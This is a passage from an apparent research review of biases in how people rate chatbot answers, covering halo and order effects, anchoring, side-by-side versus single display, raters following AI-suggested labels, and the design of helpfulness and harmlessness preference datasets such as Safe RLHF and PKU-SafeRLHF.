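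The neutral version of a chatbot is often already somewhat warm or assertive. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) rated a neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78, which is above the middle of the scale, and a warm one's at 5.66. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the assertive instruction raised rated assertiveness by only 0.15 points, while the cautious one lowered it by 0.75. Newer models also tend to sound sure of themselves. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and two later models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, advised quiz-takers, and the people used hedging words about 40% more often than the models did. Comparing ordinary answers with extra-assertive ones may therefore miss much of the effect that an assertive tone has on ratings of ordinary answers.

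Researchers can avoid these problems by keeping the text the same and changing only what people are told about it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) did this with literary passages, and found that both people and language models judged the same passage differently depending on whether it was labeled as written by a human or an AI. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine were shown with indicators of high or low confidence. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence ones at 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so an unreliable indicator affected perceived accuracy about as much as actual correctness did. This is not quite a halo effect, because people had reason to consider an indicator that is supposed to inform them about accuracy. But the small difference between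 ratings of correct and incorrect answers shows that most people could tell little about accuracy from the answers themselves.

People may also react to the same style in opposite ways. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked raters to compare scientific texts with versions that a language model had tried to improve. The raters tended to find the model's versions clearer, more exciting and slightly more authentic, although the model had received no instruction about authenticity. But on trustworthiness, some raters clearly favoured the human texts and others strongly preferred the model's. If these preferences come from a halo effect, the effect is largely individual, so averaging over several raters would cancel much of it.

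Most of the newer evidence on formatting concerns overall preference, not accuracy. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons on a French website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. After adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, or about a 54% chance in an otherwise even contest. The answers also differed in content, so the bold type may not have caused the difference in votes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers had answers to 100 questions rewritten to change one feature at a time, such as their structure or use of jargon. This gives better evidence of cause, but the study also measured which answer people preferred. Readers may prefer a well-structured answer simply because it is easier to use. Researchers would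 need to ask about accuracy separately to learn whether the structure also made the answer's claims seem truer.

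## Effects of order, side-by-side display and other people's opinions

A rater may score the same answer differently depending on which answers came before it, which answer appears beside it, and what other people have said about it. Developers have more control over these influences than over an answer's style, because they can change the order of the answers, show them one at a time, or hide other raters' scores.

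### Order within a session

Psychologists distinguish several order effects. Primacy is the tendency to give extra weight to what comes first. For example, a rater may give an answer a high mark for clarity because its opening sentence is clear, even though its later paragraphs ramble. Recency is the tendency to give extra weight to what comes last, as when a rater reads two equally good answers and picks the second because its examples are still fresh in memory. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen or given. A rater who has just given a 4 may start from 4 when marking the next answer and adjust too little. Contrast shifts a judgement away from what came before, so an ordinary answer may get a 5 because it follows a very poor one.

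Anchoring would lower the mark that follows a poor answer, and contrast would raise it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for both effects in existing datasets labelled by crowd workers. They predicted each label from the experts' label for the same item and the worker's previous label. If workers judge each item independently, the previous label should not improve the prediction.

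In one task, workers read two sentences about events and said which event had happened first. Reasonably accurate workers tended not to give the same label twice in a row. The published coefficient implies that they would repeat their previous label about 43% of the time on an item that could go either way. The figure was about 48% when workers judged whether one sentence could be inferred from another. Contrast could explain this, but so could the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical results is unlikely to continue.

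Ratings on a scale showed the opposite effect, shifting toward the previous score. Workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how much of a sentence's meaning a translation kept. When a reliable worker scored one translation one standard deviation higher, their next score rose by about 0.03 standard deviations. For workers whose scores had failed the quality checks, the rise was 0.19. Among reliable workers, the effect shrank by about two thirds between the first and last third of a set of 100, perhaps because they were still learning to use the scale at the start. A few practice items might remove part of the effect.

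At least 15 workers scored each set of translations, all in the same order. When Mathur and colleagues averaged 15 workers' scores, translations that followed a high-scoring one still scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one, compared with 0.18 for a single worker. These differences are not adjusted for the translations' own quality, so they may partly reflect good translations happening to follow other good ones. Still, averaging could not remove an influence that affected every worker at the same point. Mathur and colleagues expect little harm to comparisons between translation systems, because each system's output appeared at random places in the sequence. They worry more about the scores of individual translations, particularly when developers use them to train automatic metrics. Reward models also depend on judgements of individual answers.

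Another dataset suggests that rating one quality at a time may have a drawback. Workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were, and Mathur and colleagues found no reliable sequence effect for any single emotion. They suggest that the six other ratings between one anger rating and the next may have weakened the effect, though the dataset may also have been too small to show one. If the other ratings did weaken it, a rater who marks only accuracy would be more prone to it, because each accuracy mark directly follows another. Kahneman's advice to mark every student's first answer before any second answer would have the same drawback.

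### Long sessions and the order of questions

Raters' judgments may also change gradually during a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 people who marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, in batches of 50. Annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to mark the fiftieth tweet as hateful than the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to mark it as offensive. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause, but they could not test this because the 15 people who labelled each batch all saw its tweets in the same order.

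The fixed order also makes the result less certain than the published standard errors suggest. Those errors are about the size expected from 44,550 independent labels, but up to 15 of the labels are for the same tweet in the same position. If annotators' labels for a tweet have a correlation of, say, 0.3, the true standard errors are about 2.3 times as large. Chance could then plausibly explain the trend for hate speech, but it would still be an unlikely explanation for the trend for offensive language.

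The layout of the task seems to have mattered more than a tweet's place in the batch. Some annotators saw both labels on one screen. Others went through all 50 tweets for one label, then again for the other. According to the fitted trends, a tweet in the middle of a batch had a 27% chance of being labelled hate speech on the single screen and 32% to 33% when annotators judged the two labels in separate passes. For offensive language, the chance was 52% on the single screen, 59% when annotators judged it in the first pass and 54% in the second.

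These figures do not show which layout gave more accurate labels. Someone who sees both options together may tick only the one that fits best, even if both apply. The drop from 59% to 54% is consistent with fatigue, since annotators on the second pass had already judged 50 tweets. But they had also just judged the same tweets for hate speech, which may have made insults seem milder by comparison.

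*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. This may be because people who have already labelled a tweet offensive take "hate speech" to mean something worse. *RankME*'s workers may similarly have understood "quality" differently on the joint form.

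### An anchor before or after the evidence

A number from outside the rater's own sequence of marks can also act as an anchor. In Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), *Bias by Necessity*, people estimated eight quantities, including the length of the Mississippi and the top speed of a penguin. The researchers recruited 312 participants and analysed data from 289. Everyone saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, either before or after reading some background information.

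Wu and colleagues measured how far each estimate lay from the anchor, as a share of the distance between the anchor and the true value. The average was 51% when the anchor came before the background and 68% when it came after. Estimates therefore stayed closer to the anchor when people saw it first, which is evidence of a primacy effect, even though people who saw it last had it fresher in their minds. In a second experiment with 175 people, order had a larger effect when people had to remember a six-digit number, which suggests that distracted raters may be more vulnerable to order effects.

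The size of the effect is uncertain. Wu and colleagues report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, but calculating it from their averages and test statistic gives between 0.75 and 0.8. Their participants were estimating quantities that most people don't know, whereas raters can look at the answer they are judging and may rely less on an anchor. If the result does carry over, a provisional score or an average from other raters would distort ratings more if shown above an answer than below it.

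### What random order changes

Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the one on the left 60% of the time. If answer A is always on the left, it will win about 60% of the votes whether a hundred people vote or a thousand. If the arrangement is random for each rater, each answer will be on the left about half the time and should get about half the votes.

The Bradley-Terry formula can include this preference for one side as an extra term, δ:

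P(left answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_left − r_right + δ)))

A value of 0.4 for δ produces the 60% in the example. If one answer scores a full point higher than the other, it would win 73% of comparisons without an order effect. With δ at 0.4, it wins 80% when it is on the left and 65% when it is on the right, or 72% on average. With random order, the reward model would therefore estimate a gap of 0.96 instead of 1, which is close to correct.

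Each choice, however, came from a rater who saw only one arrangement, so the left-hand position can still influence it. Randomising only ensures that this influence favours each answer equally often. If a developer collects one choice per pair, the position effect makes the label noisier. With many choices per pair, most of this noise averages out.

If the previous answer pushes a mark up or down by 0.1 points, the average from 15 raters who all see the same order will also be wrong by 0.1. If each rater gets a different random order and the push is equally likely to go either way, the typical error of the average falls to about 0.03, although each individual mark is still wrong by 0.1. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a separate random order for each worker. Shuffling the answers once and giving everyone the same sequence doesn't reduce the error in the average.

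Some current studies combine these precautions. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked 12 students and researchers to compare chatbot answers that differed in where an advertisement appeared. They randomised which version appeared first, shuffled the tasks so that the same product never came up twice in a row, and included a term like δ in their analysis. (The language models that judged the same pairs were inconsistent in 31.4% of cases when the versions changed places.)

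The published total of 18,576 human judgements works out to one per question for each pair, so any order effect is still present in the individual labels. The average preferences were stable, however. When Ai and colleagues randomly split the conversations into halves, the two halves gave almost the same estimates of where people preferred the advertisement, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 for overall preference. The same 12 people rated both halves, so this stability does not rule out a bias they shared.

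Random order does not correct for changes in how raters judge answers as a session goes on. If tired raters overlook more harmful statements, shuffling spreads the missed statements evenly across the answers. This makes comparisons between answers fairer, but the estimated share of harmful answers is still too low. Shorter sessions would help, as would estimating how ratings change with position and adjusting for it.

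Shuffling the questions on a form does not prevent halo either. If half the raters judge accuracy first and the other half judge helpfulness first, the first group's impression of accuracy can affect its helpfulness marks, and the reverse can happen in the second group. Shuffling balances out the effect of question order on the averages, but each rater's marks for the two criteria may be as strongly correlated as before. Ito and Kashima found signs of halo on their joint form even though they had shuffled its criteria.

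### One answer at a time or two together

Showing answers one at a time keeps each from influencing the judgement of the other, but it also takes away information. In four experiments with college students, Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, found that people may prefer one option when they see two side by side (joint evaluation) and the other when they see each alone (separate evaluation). Hsee's terms refer to how many options a person sees at once, whereas joint and separate rating refer to how many criteria a person judges.

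Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) describes an example with two second-hand dictionaries. One has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other has 10,000 entries and is like new. When people judge each dictionary alone, they tend to value the intact one more, because a torn cover is plainly a defect but few people know how many entries a dictionary should have. When they see the two side by side, they prefer the torn one because they can see that it has twice as many entries.

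With dictionaries, a person could reasonably care more about the cover. The separate judgement is harder to defend in a later experiment by Hsee (1998). When judging the sets separately, people rated a set of 24 intact dishes more favourably than a set that contained the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. The order reversed when people saw both sets together. Anyone can throw away the broken dishes and keep the extra seven, so in this case comparison corrected a mistake. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many such reversals and argue that separate judgements depend heavily on qualities that are easy to assess alone, even when others are more important.

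A rater who sees only one answer from an assistant can easily judge its tone and layout, but often not its completeness. Suppose someone asks about the risks of a medicine. One answer neatly lists five, and another lists eight in a dense paragraph, including the most dangerous. A rater who sees only the neat answer has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, but can notice the missing risks when both answers are shown. Comparison can also expose false statements. If two answers give different dates for a treaty, at least one is wrong, and the rater has a reason to check the date. Seeing answers side by side may therefore weaken the halo effect of a pleasant style.

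This works only if the answers differ on the point in question and the rater investigates the difference. If two models have learned the same false date, their answers will match. A comparison also makes differences in length more obvious, which may be one reason Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated long answers as more accurate.

Which display is better also depends on what the developer wants to know. Most users see one answer at a time, so ratings of single answers may better predict their satisfaction. But if raters miss a gap or a false date in a single answer, users will probably miss it too and may act on the answer. Satisfaction is then a poor guide to the answer's quality, and side-by-side comparison gives the developer information that users need but lack.

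### When ratings and rankings conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two ways of judging answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, and also compared pairs of the same answers, saying which was better or that the two were equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, so an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and two 5s counted as a tie.

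The two methods gave different verdicts on 58% of 500 pairs. The 42% agreement is only modestly better than chance, since random choices among three equally common verdicts would match about a third of the time. However, a tie under one method and a slight preference under the other counted as a disagreement, and ties were likely because people gave many answers the top mark of 7. Bansal and colleagues found that the pairs with conflicting verdicts were closer in perceived quality than the others, so many of the conflicts may involve pairs where the choice made little difference.

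Some of the disagreement would have appeared even without a change of method. One annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Separating the effect of the display from ordinary disagreement would require a group that used the same method twice.

Bansal and colleagues report that annotators gave denser answers higher ratings when they saw answers one at a time, but favoured accuracy when they compared answers. Hsee's explanation would predict this if density is easy to notice and accuracy is easier to judge against another answer. The finding comes from a qualitative analysis of cases, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied density and accuracy independently.

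Whether people rated answers singly or compared them also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of several Alpaca answers. When people compared the picks with reference answers, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated single answers instead, the comparison-trained model improved it by 4 points and the rating-trained model by 5. A developer who uses the same format for training feedback and evaluation may therefore overestimate the benefit of that format.

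### How much judgements change on their own

People may change their minds even when the order, display and question stay the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

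The ten participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had first called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so not all changes were complete reversals. With only 75 comparisons from ten people, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

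A simple model helps to interpret the 68%. It assumes that each person has a stable preference for one answer in every pair, and that each of their two choices matches it with probability q, independently of the other. The choices agree if both match the preference or both depart from it, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8, so under this model about one choice in five goes against the person's preference. The model ignores ties, which makes people look less consistent than they are, and any memory of the first choice, which would make them look more consistent.

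These people were judging answers to their own questions, so unfamiliarity with the topic or the user's needs is unlikely to explain the changes. The result also helps in judging the size of effects in other experiments. A rater who changes a verdict after the layout changes might have changed it anyway, so researchers need a comparison group that repeats the original task.

Changes that are independent across raters tend to cancel out in an average, but they limit what a developer can learn from one choice by one rater. Keeping only strong preferences, as the researchers did when testing their reward model, may reduce the noise, but it also excludes close cases.

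### Seeing someone else's verdict

Raters who see each other's marks can become more accurate individually while their average becomes less accurate. Suppose five raters make independent errors, each with a variance of 1. The average of their marks then has an error variance of 0.20. If four of them see the first rater's mark and move their own 30% of the way towards it, the error variance of each of the four falls to 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, because each mark now combines two opinions. But all five marks now contain the first rater's error, so the error variance of the average rises to 0.27, about the same as for 3.7 independent raters.

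The four raters also agree more closely with each other, so a developer who checks only agreement would think the ratings had improved. The calculation assumes that all five raters are equally competent. If the first mark came from an expert, following it could improve the average.

A language model can take the place of the first rater and give everyone the same suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* The main task was to assign themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family, to 200 excerpts from conversations about health in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw none.

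The workers' majority vote included 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions and between 81% and 87% when they did, whether or not the researchers disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. These increases are far larger than one would expect from workers changing their minds between sessions, and the shift was consistently toward GPT-4's labels.

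Haste does not seem to explain the effect. Workers who saw suggestions took longer per excerpt, although they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed about as many basic comprehension checks as the other workers and said they were more confident in their work. Many may have found the suggestions plausible and seen no reason to reject them.

GPT-4's suggestions changed the conclusions that a researcher would draw from the labels. Without suggestions, the workers found 4 excerpts in which people based decisions about vaccination on data, compared with 19 when they saw the suggestions. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better at the task. Its average F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and unwarranted labels, was 0.47 against the labels of workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of workers who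 had seen them. A developer who evaluated GPT-4 using labels made with its suggestions would partly be comparing the model with itself.

Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows that workers who saw the model's suggestions no longer made judgements independently of the model or of each other. It does not show that the suggestions made the labels worse, because the themes were open to interpretation, workers often disagreed even without suggestions, and there was no outside standard of accuracy. The workers labelled excerpts of conversation, so the effect on ratings of an assistant's answers could be larger or smaller.

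*Fooling the Crowd with Deep Learning-based Methods* (2019) provides evidence on accuracy from a different task, in which people located and graded cells in microscope images with or without computer-prepared labels. The prepared labels could increase accuracy at all levels of skill, and they cut working time by 30%. But the researchers had deliberately raised the grades of some cells in the prepared labels, and participants failed to correct two thirds of these. They were much better at adding cells that the computer had missed. The two experts with the highest scores did about 2% worse with the prepared labels, because they accepted some of the raised grades.

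Anyone who looks at the image can see that a cell is missing, but to notice a wrong grade they have to work out the grade themselves, when they have already seen the suggested one. Similarly, a rater who sees a model's verdict on an answer may notice that the model overlooked a spelling mistake but accept its assessment of a technical claim. Raters would therefore need to submit their own mark before seeing the suggestion. If they can then revise it and the developer keeps both marks, the difference shows how much the suggestion changed each rater's mark, and the first marks can still be used as independent judgements.

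## What preference datasets and their collection methods show

Developers collect far more ratings than psychologists do, but they collect them to train assistants, not to study raters. Several have collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, mainly because the two aims can conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Such conflicts make an overall choice hard to interpret even if raters judge each quality perfectly. The halo effect is a different problem, in which a pleasant tone can affect ratings of accuracy whether or not any aims conflict.

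### Anthropic's two tasks

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons of responses from its own language models, mostly those with 52 billion parameters. Crowd workers talked with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with work such as editing a document and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

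The two tasks therefore produced judgements of different conversations. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, probably because a model that learns to favour compliant answers will also favour them when the user asks for something harmful. Bai and colleagues solved this by training on a mixture of both datasets. The worse-than-chance results show that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, but not whether separate tasks reduce halo effects. To test that, Anthropic would have needed some workers to judge both qualities together and others to judge them separately, on the same pairs of responses.

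The tasks did not measure accuracy separately. Workers in the helpfulness task made one choice that covered both helpfulness and honesty, so a confident tone could influence that choice as it influences any overall preference. Bai and colleagues did not focus on honesty, because they thought techniques other than human feedback might train it better.

A later audit, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), found many doubtful labels in this dataset. It compared the workers' choices with the scores of eight reward models that had done well on a standard test. On 21% of the helpfulness comparisons and 39% of the harmlessness comparisons, at most three of the eight models agreed with the worker. In one example, the worker chose an answer that recommended asking a dog what it wanted for Christmas over one that suggested a dog bed and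 toys.

To find the causes, Yeh and colleagues had three new annotators judge 160 of the comparisons again and explain their choices. Unlike the original workers, the new annotators could also say that both responses were good or both bad. When the original choice conflicted with the scores of all eight reward models and the judgments of most of the new annotators, it was a plain mistake 64% of the time. When the new annotators disagreed with each other, the most common causes were different thresholds for an acceptable answer (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions that depended on personal taste (28%).

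These figures do not measure halo effects. Reward models that favour the same confident or friendly wording as people do would agree with a choice caused by a halo effect. The audit does point to a weakness of forced choices, since the annotators judged both responses bad in many of the harmlessness comparisons. A worker who finds two responses equally harmful must choose between them based on some other quality.

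### Two judgements of the same answers

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators compare the same pairs of answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The answers came from Alpaca-7B and from versions of it that the researchers at Peking University had trained further. Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked two answers to the same prompt separately on each criterion, with instructions to treat the criteria independently. For a question about how to become a serial killer, for example, they were supposed to rank a detailed answer as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless.

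Dai and colleagues call this decoupling, and say it keeps tension between the two aims from biasing the feedback. This report calls it joint rating, because the same person ranks the answers on both criteria. An annotator who has just labelled an answer unsafe may also rank it lower for helpfulness. Early discussions with the annotation team suggested that workers might find the artificial separation hard to understand, so the researchers wrote a guide explaining the difference. Clear instructions can prevent misunderstanding, but they can't prevent an influence that raters don't notice, and most of Nisbett and Wilson's students didn't notice it.

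Dai and colleagues also collected a single overall preference for answers from the first round of training. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If they had to choose one of two answers and chance agreement was 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.23, 0.38 and 0.33. Splitting the question into helpfulness and safety improved agreement, but only to a modest level. InstructGPT's labellers agreed more often than Dai and colleagues' annotators did on either split question, even when giving overall rankings, so the choice of prompts, answers and raters can matter more than the split.

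The improvement could have occurred without any halo effect. Suppose annotators always agree about which answer is more helpful and which is safer, but in 40% of pairs the more helpful answer is not the safer one. If half of the annotators prioritise safety and half prioritise helpfulness, two randomly chosen annotators will agree on all of the other 60% of pairs and on half of the 40%, so their overall choices will match 80% of the time. Asking about each criterion separately raises agreement to 100% because nobody has to weigh one against the other.

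The researchers also checked samples of the annotators' work and agreed with at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones. This supports the idea that the separate questions were clearer, but 90% was also the minimum for accepting a batch of annotations, so the higher figure may partly reflect which batches passed. To join the project, annotators also had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers in a test. This selected people who judged as the researchers did, so their agreement is weak evidence about any bias that the researchers shared.

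### Training on one judgement or two

Dai and colleagues used the two sets of rankings to train two models. A reward model scores helpfulness. A cost model scores harmfulness, and also learns from the safe and unsafe labels, so that a cost above zero means an answer is probably unsafe. The assistant's training then aims for the highest average reward while keeping the average cost, plus a safety margin, at or below zero. The algorithm does this by minimising

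−average reward + λ × (average cost + margin)

where λ is the weight on harm. If answers exceed the limit, the algorithm raises λ and harm counts for more. Once answers are safe enough, it lowers λ and the assistant can concentrate on being helpful.

Ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences made Alpaca-7B notably more helpful, but improved its harmlessness much less than the new method did. This comparison cannot isolate the benefit of splitting the judgement, because the new method also added a cost model and an adjustable penalty. Another experiment suggests that the penalty mattered. Dai and colleagues tried combining the reward and cost models with a fixed weight instead, and all seven weights they tested gave worse results than the adjustable one, according to GPT-4's comparisons of the answers. Both approaches used the same raters' judgements, so the difference must have come from the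 training algorithm.

A larger dataset from the same university has the same problem. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected an overall preference and separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness for each of 166,800 comparisons of answers from models based on Llama 2 and Llama 3. They trained three versions of Alpaca on each kind of preference. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of the version it started from.

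| Starting model | Helpfulness, overall preference | Helpfulness, separate preferences | Harmlessness, overall preference | Harmlessness, separate preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate preferences gave better results in all six comparisons, although one gain was only 0.4 points. But Ji and colleagues again used ordinary RLHF for the overall preferences and the Safe RLHF algorithm for the separate ones. They also trained the same three models on separate preferences from BeaverTails, an earlier dataset. On every measure, those models improved less than the models trained on the new dataset's overall preferences, so separating the judgements evidently doesn't make up for weaker answers or less careful labels.

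The new dataset allows a fairer test because it has both separate rankings and overall preferences for the same pairs of answers. Researchers could combine the two separate rankings into one preference and train on it with ordinary RLHF, so that only the labels would differ from the overall condition. This would still test how the question is worded, not whether different people should answer each part.

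Ji and colleagues also had people and AI systems jointly label the answers' safety, and say this made the labels more consistent. But labels can become more consistent because people follow the AI's suggestions, as they did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

### What "helpfulness" still combines

Rating helpfulness separately from harmlessness still combines many qualities in one judgment. Dai and colleagues' guidelines define helpfulness by clarity, relevance and quality. When GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers for helpfulness, its instructions listed accurate information alongside politeness, professionalism and depth of explanation. A rater who follows such a definition is right to give a polite answer a higher mark, but nobody can tell from the mark whether the politeness also made the answer seem more accurate.

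A more recent guide separates helpfulness from safety more strictly. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, has raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3, and they must ignore all safety concerns and moral responsibility. A well-structured, detailed answer should get a relatively high score even if it raises ethical concerns, while a refusal without further explanation should get 0. Because structure is part of the criterion, a preference for it here is not a halo effect.

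These rules tend to make helpfulness and safety negatively correlated on dangerous prompts, because a bare refusal is usually safe but automatically counts as unhelpful. A halo effect raises the correlation, as when a rater who disapproves of a dangerous answer also marks down its helpfulness. The two effects can cancel out. If the true qualities had a covariance of −0.5 and raters' impressions added 0.5, the ratings would be uncorrelated despite a strong halo effect.

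### Which data could separate true from illusory halo

Ji and colleagues examined how their labels for 19 categories of harm overlapped. Economic crime and white-collar crime correlated at 0.55, which they attribute to real overlap between the two. This is plausible because fraud by a company director belongs in both categories. But an annotator who has decided that an answer is criminal might also tick both boxes without considering each one, which would produce a similar correlation. Most of the other categories had low or negative correlations. This doesn't show that annotators judged each category independently, because the researchers generated the prompts for each category separately, and an answer to a prompt about animal abuse will seldom involve cybercrime.

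More ratings of the same kind would estimate these correlations more precisely but would not divide them into true and illusory halo. That requires other comparisons. In the earlier example with accuracy and helpfulness, the true qualities had a covariance of 0.2, and the rater's impression had a variance of 0.5, half of it shared between raters. Three comparisons would give different results:

| What is compared, for the same answers | Covariance | What it includes |
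|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and helpfulness marks from one rater | 0.70 | True link, shared halo, individual halo |
| Accuracy mark from one rater, helpfulness mark from another | 0.45 | True link, shared halo |
| Result of a fact check, helpfulness mark from a rater | 0.20 | True link |

The first figure minus the second is 0.25, which measures individual halo, and the second minus the third is also 0.25, which measures shared halo. A developer therefore needs some answers for which different people judge each criterion, and some with a fact check as the standard. Raters who mark everything generously would also raise the first figure, so the developer has to subtract each person's average mark before comparing the figures.

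If the fact-checkers also read the answer and like its tone, the calculation will count part of the shared halo as a true link. Having them check isolated claims, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend, or using questions with known answers would reduce this risk.

Having a rater mark the same answer for accuracy twice separates random noise from whatever stays the same between the marks, including a lasting impression of the answer. In the example, a single mark has a variance of 2 and the two marks would have a covariance of 1.5, so the remaining 0.5 is noise. The covariance combines 1 from true quality with 0.5 from the impression, and repetition alone cannot separate these. A rater who always gives friendly answers too much credit for accuracy will therefore look reliable.

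Developers often cannot make these comparisons afterwards, as Anthropic's procedure shows. The same worker held the conversation and chose between the responses, judging them on only one of the two criteria. The data therefore contain no second rater's judgment on the other criterion, and researchers would have to collect one.

### Inconsistent raters

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) examines how consistent people's ratings are. It had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). It used prompts instead of answers so that the data would not depend on a particular assistant. Raters saw a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as an example of a 100. They were asked to place everything else between these according to their own values.

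Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use these ratings to argue that much human feedback does not reflect stable preferences. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points. If so, which raters are selected could greatly affect what a safety model learns. However, both the measure of inconsistency and the two figures need a closer look.

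To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues first sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the theme labels on which three language models agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of the person's scores. They then divided it by the variance they would expect if they drew the same number of prompts at random from everything that person had rated:

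inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance for random prompts

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a low ratio as a sign of stable ones.

However, prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues deliberately generated prompts that ranged from benign to dangerous. Suppose five prompts about children become steadily worse, and one rater scores them 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. If this rater's scores for random prompts have a variance of 900, the ratio of within-theme variance to random-prompt variance is 562.5/900, or about 0.63. Another rater, with the same variance for random prompts, is alarmed by any mention of children and gives scores of 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, for a ratio of about 0.01. The second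 rater counts as far more consistent, although the first may have read the prompts more carefully.

The ratio therefore does not measure halo, and the two can even move in opposite directions. In the example, the second rater's scores looked consistent because one salient feature of the prompts, their topic, dominated the rater's judgement of harm. The raters also judged only one criterion, so the data cannot be used to test whether their judgement of one quality influenced their judgement of another. And because they rated prompts, an assistant's tone could not have influenced them.

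One of the main findings is that raters with low ratios gave higher harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and a person's mean score. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive. The example above offers another explanation, which is that people who give nearly every prompt on an alarming theme a high score will have both a high mean and a low ratio, whether or not their preferences are more stable than other people's.

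Raters with ratios below the median gave scores that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of raters above it. The two groups are about the same size, so the mean for all raters lies roughly halfway between the group means. Removing the less consistent half, those above the median, would still raise the overall mean substantially, but by about 6.6 points rather than 13.

The 18.6% is harder to reconcile with the detailed results. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and classed a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above the midpoint of 50. The verdict differed from the full pool's for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published percentage may combine them. If it does, it overstates how often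 removing the inconsistent raters changes the verdict.

Some verdicts would have changed no matter which raters the researchers removed. Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases, so they designed 64% of the prompts to fall near the middle of the range of harm, where a small change in scores can push a prompt across the midpoint. Removing the same number of raters at random would show how many of the 17 changes were related to inconsistency.

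### Repeated and reworded items

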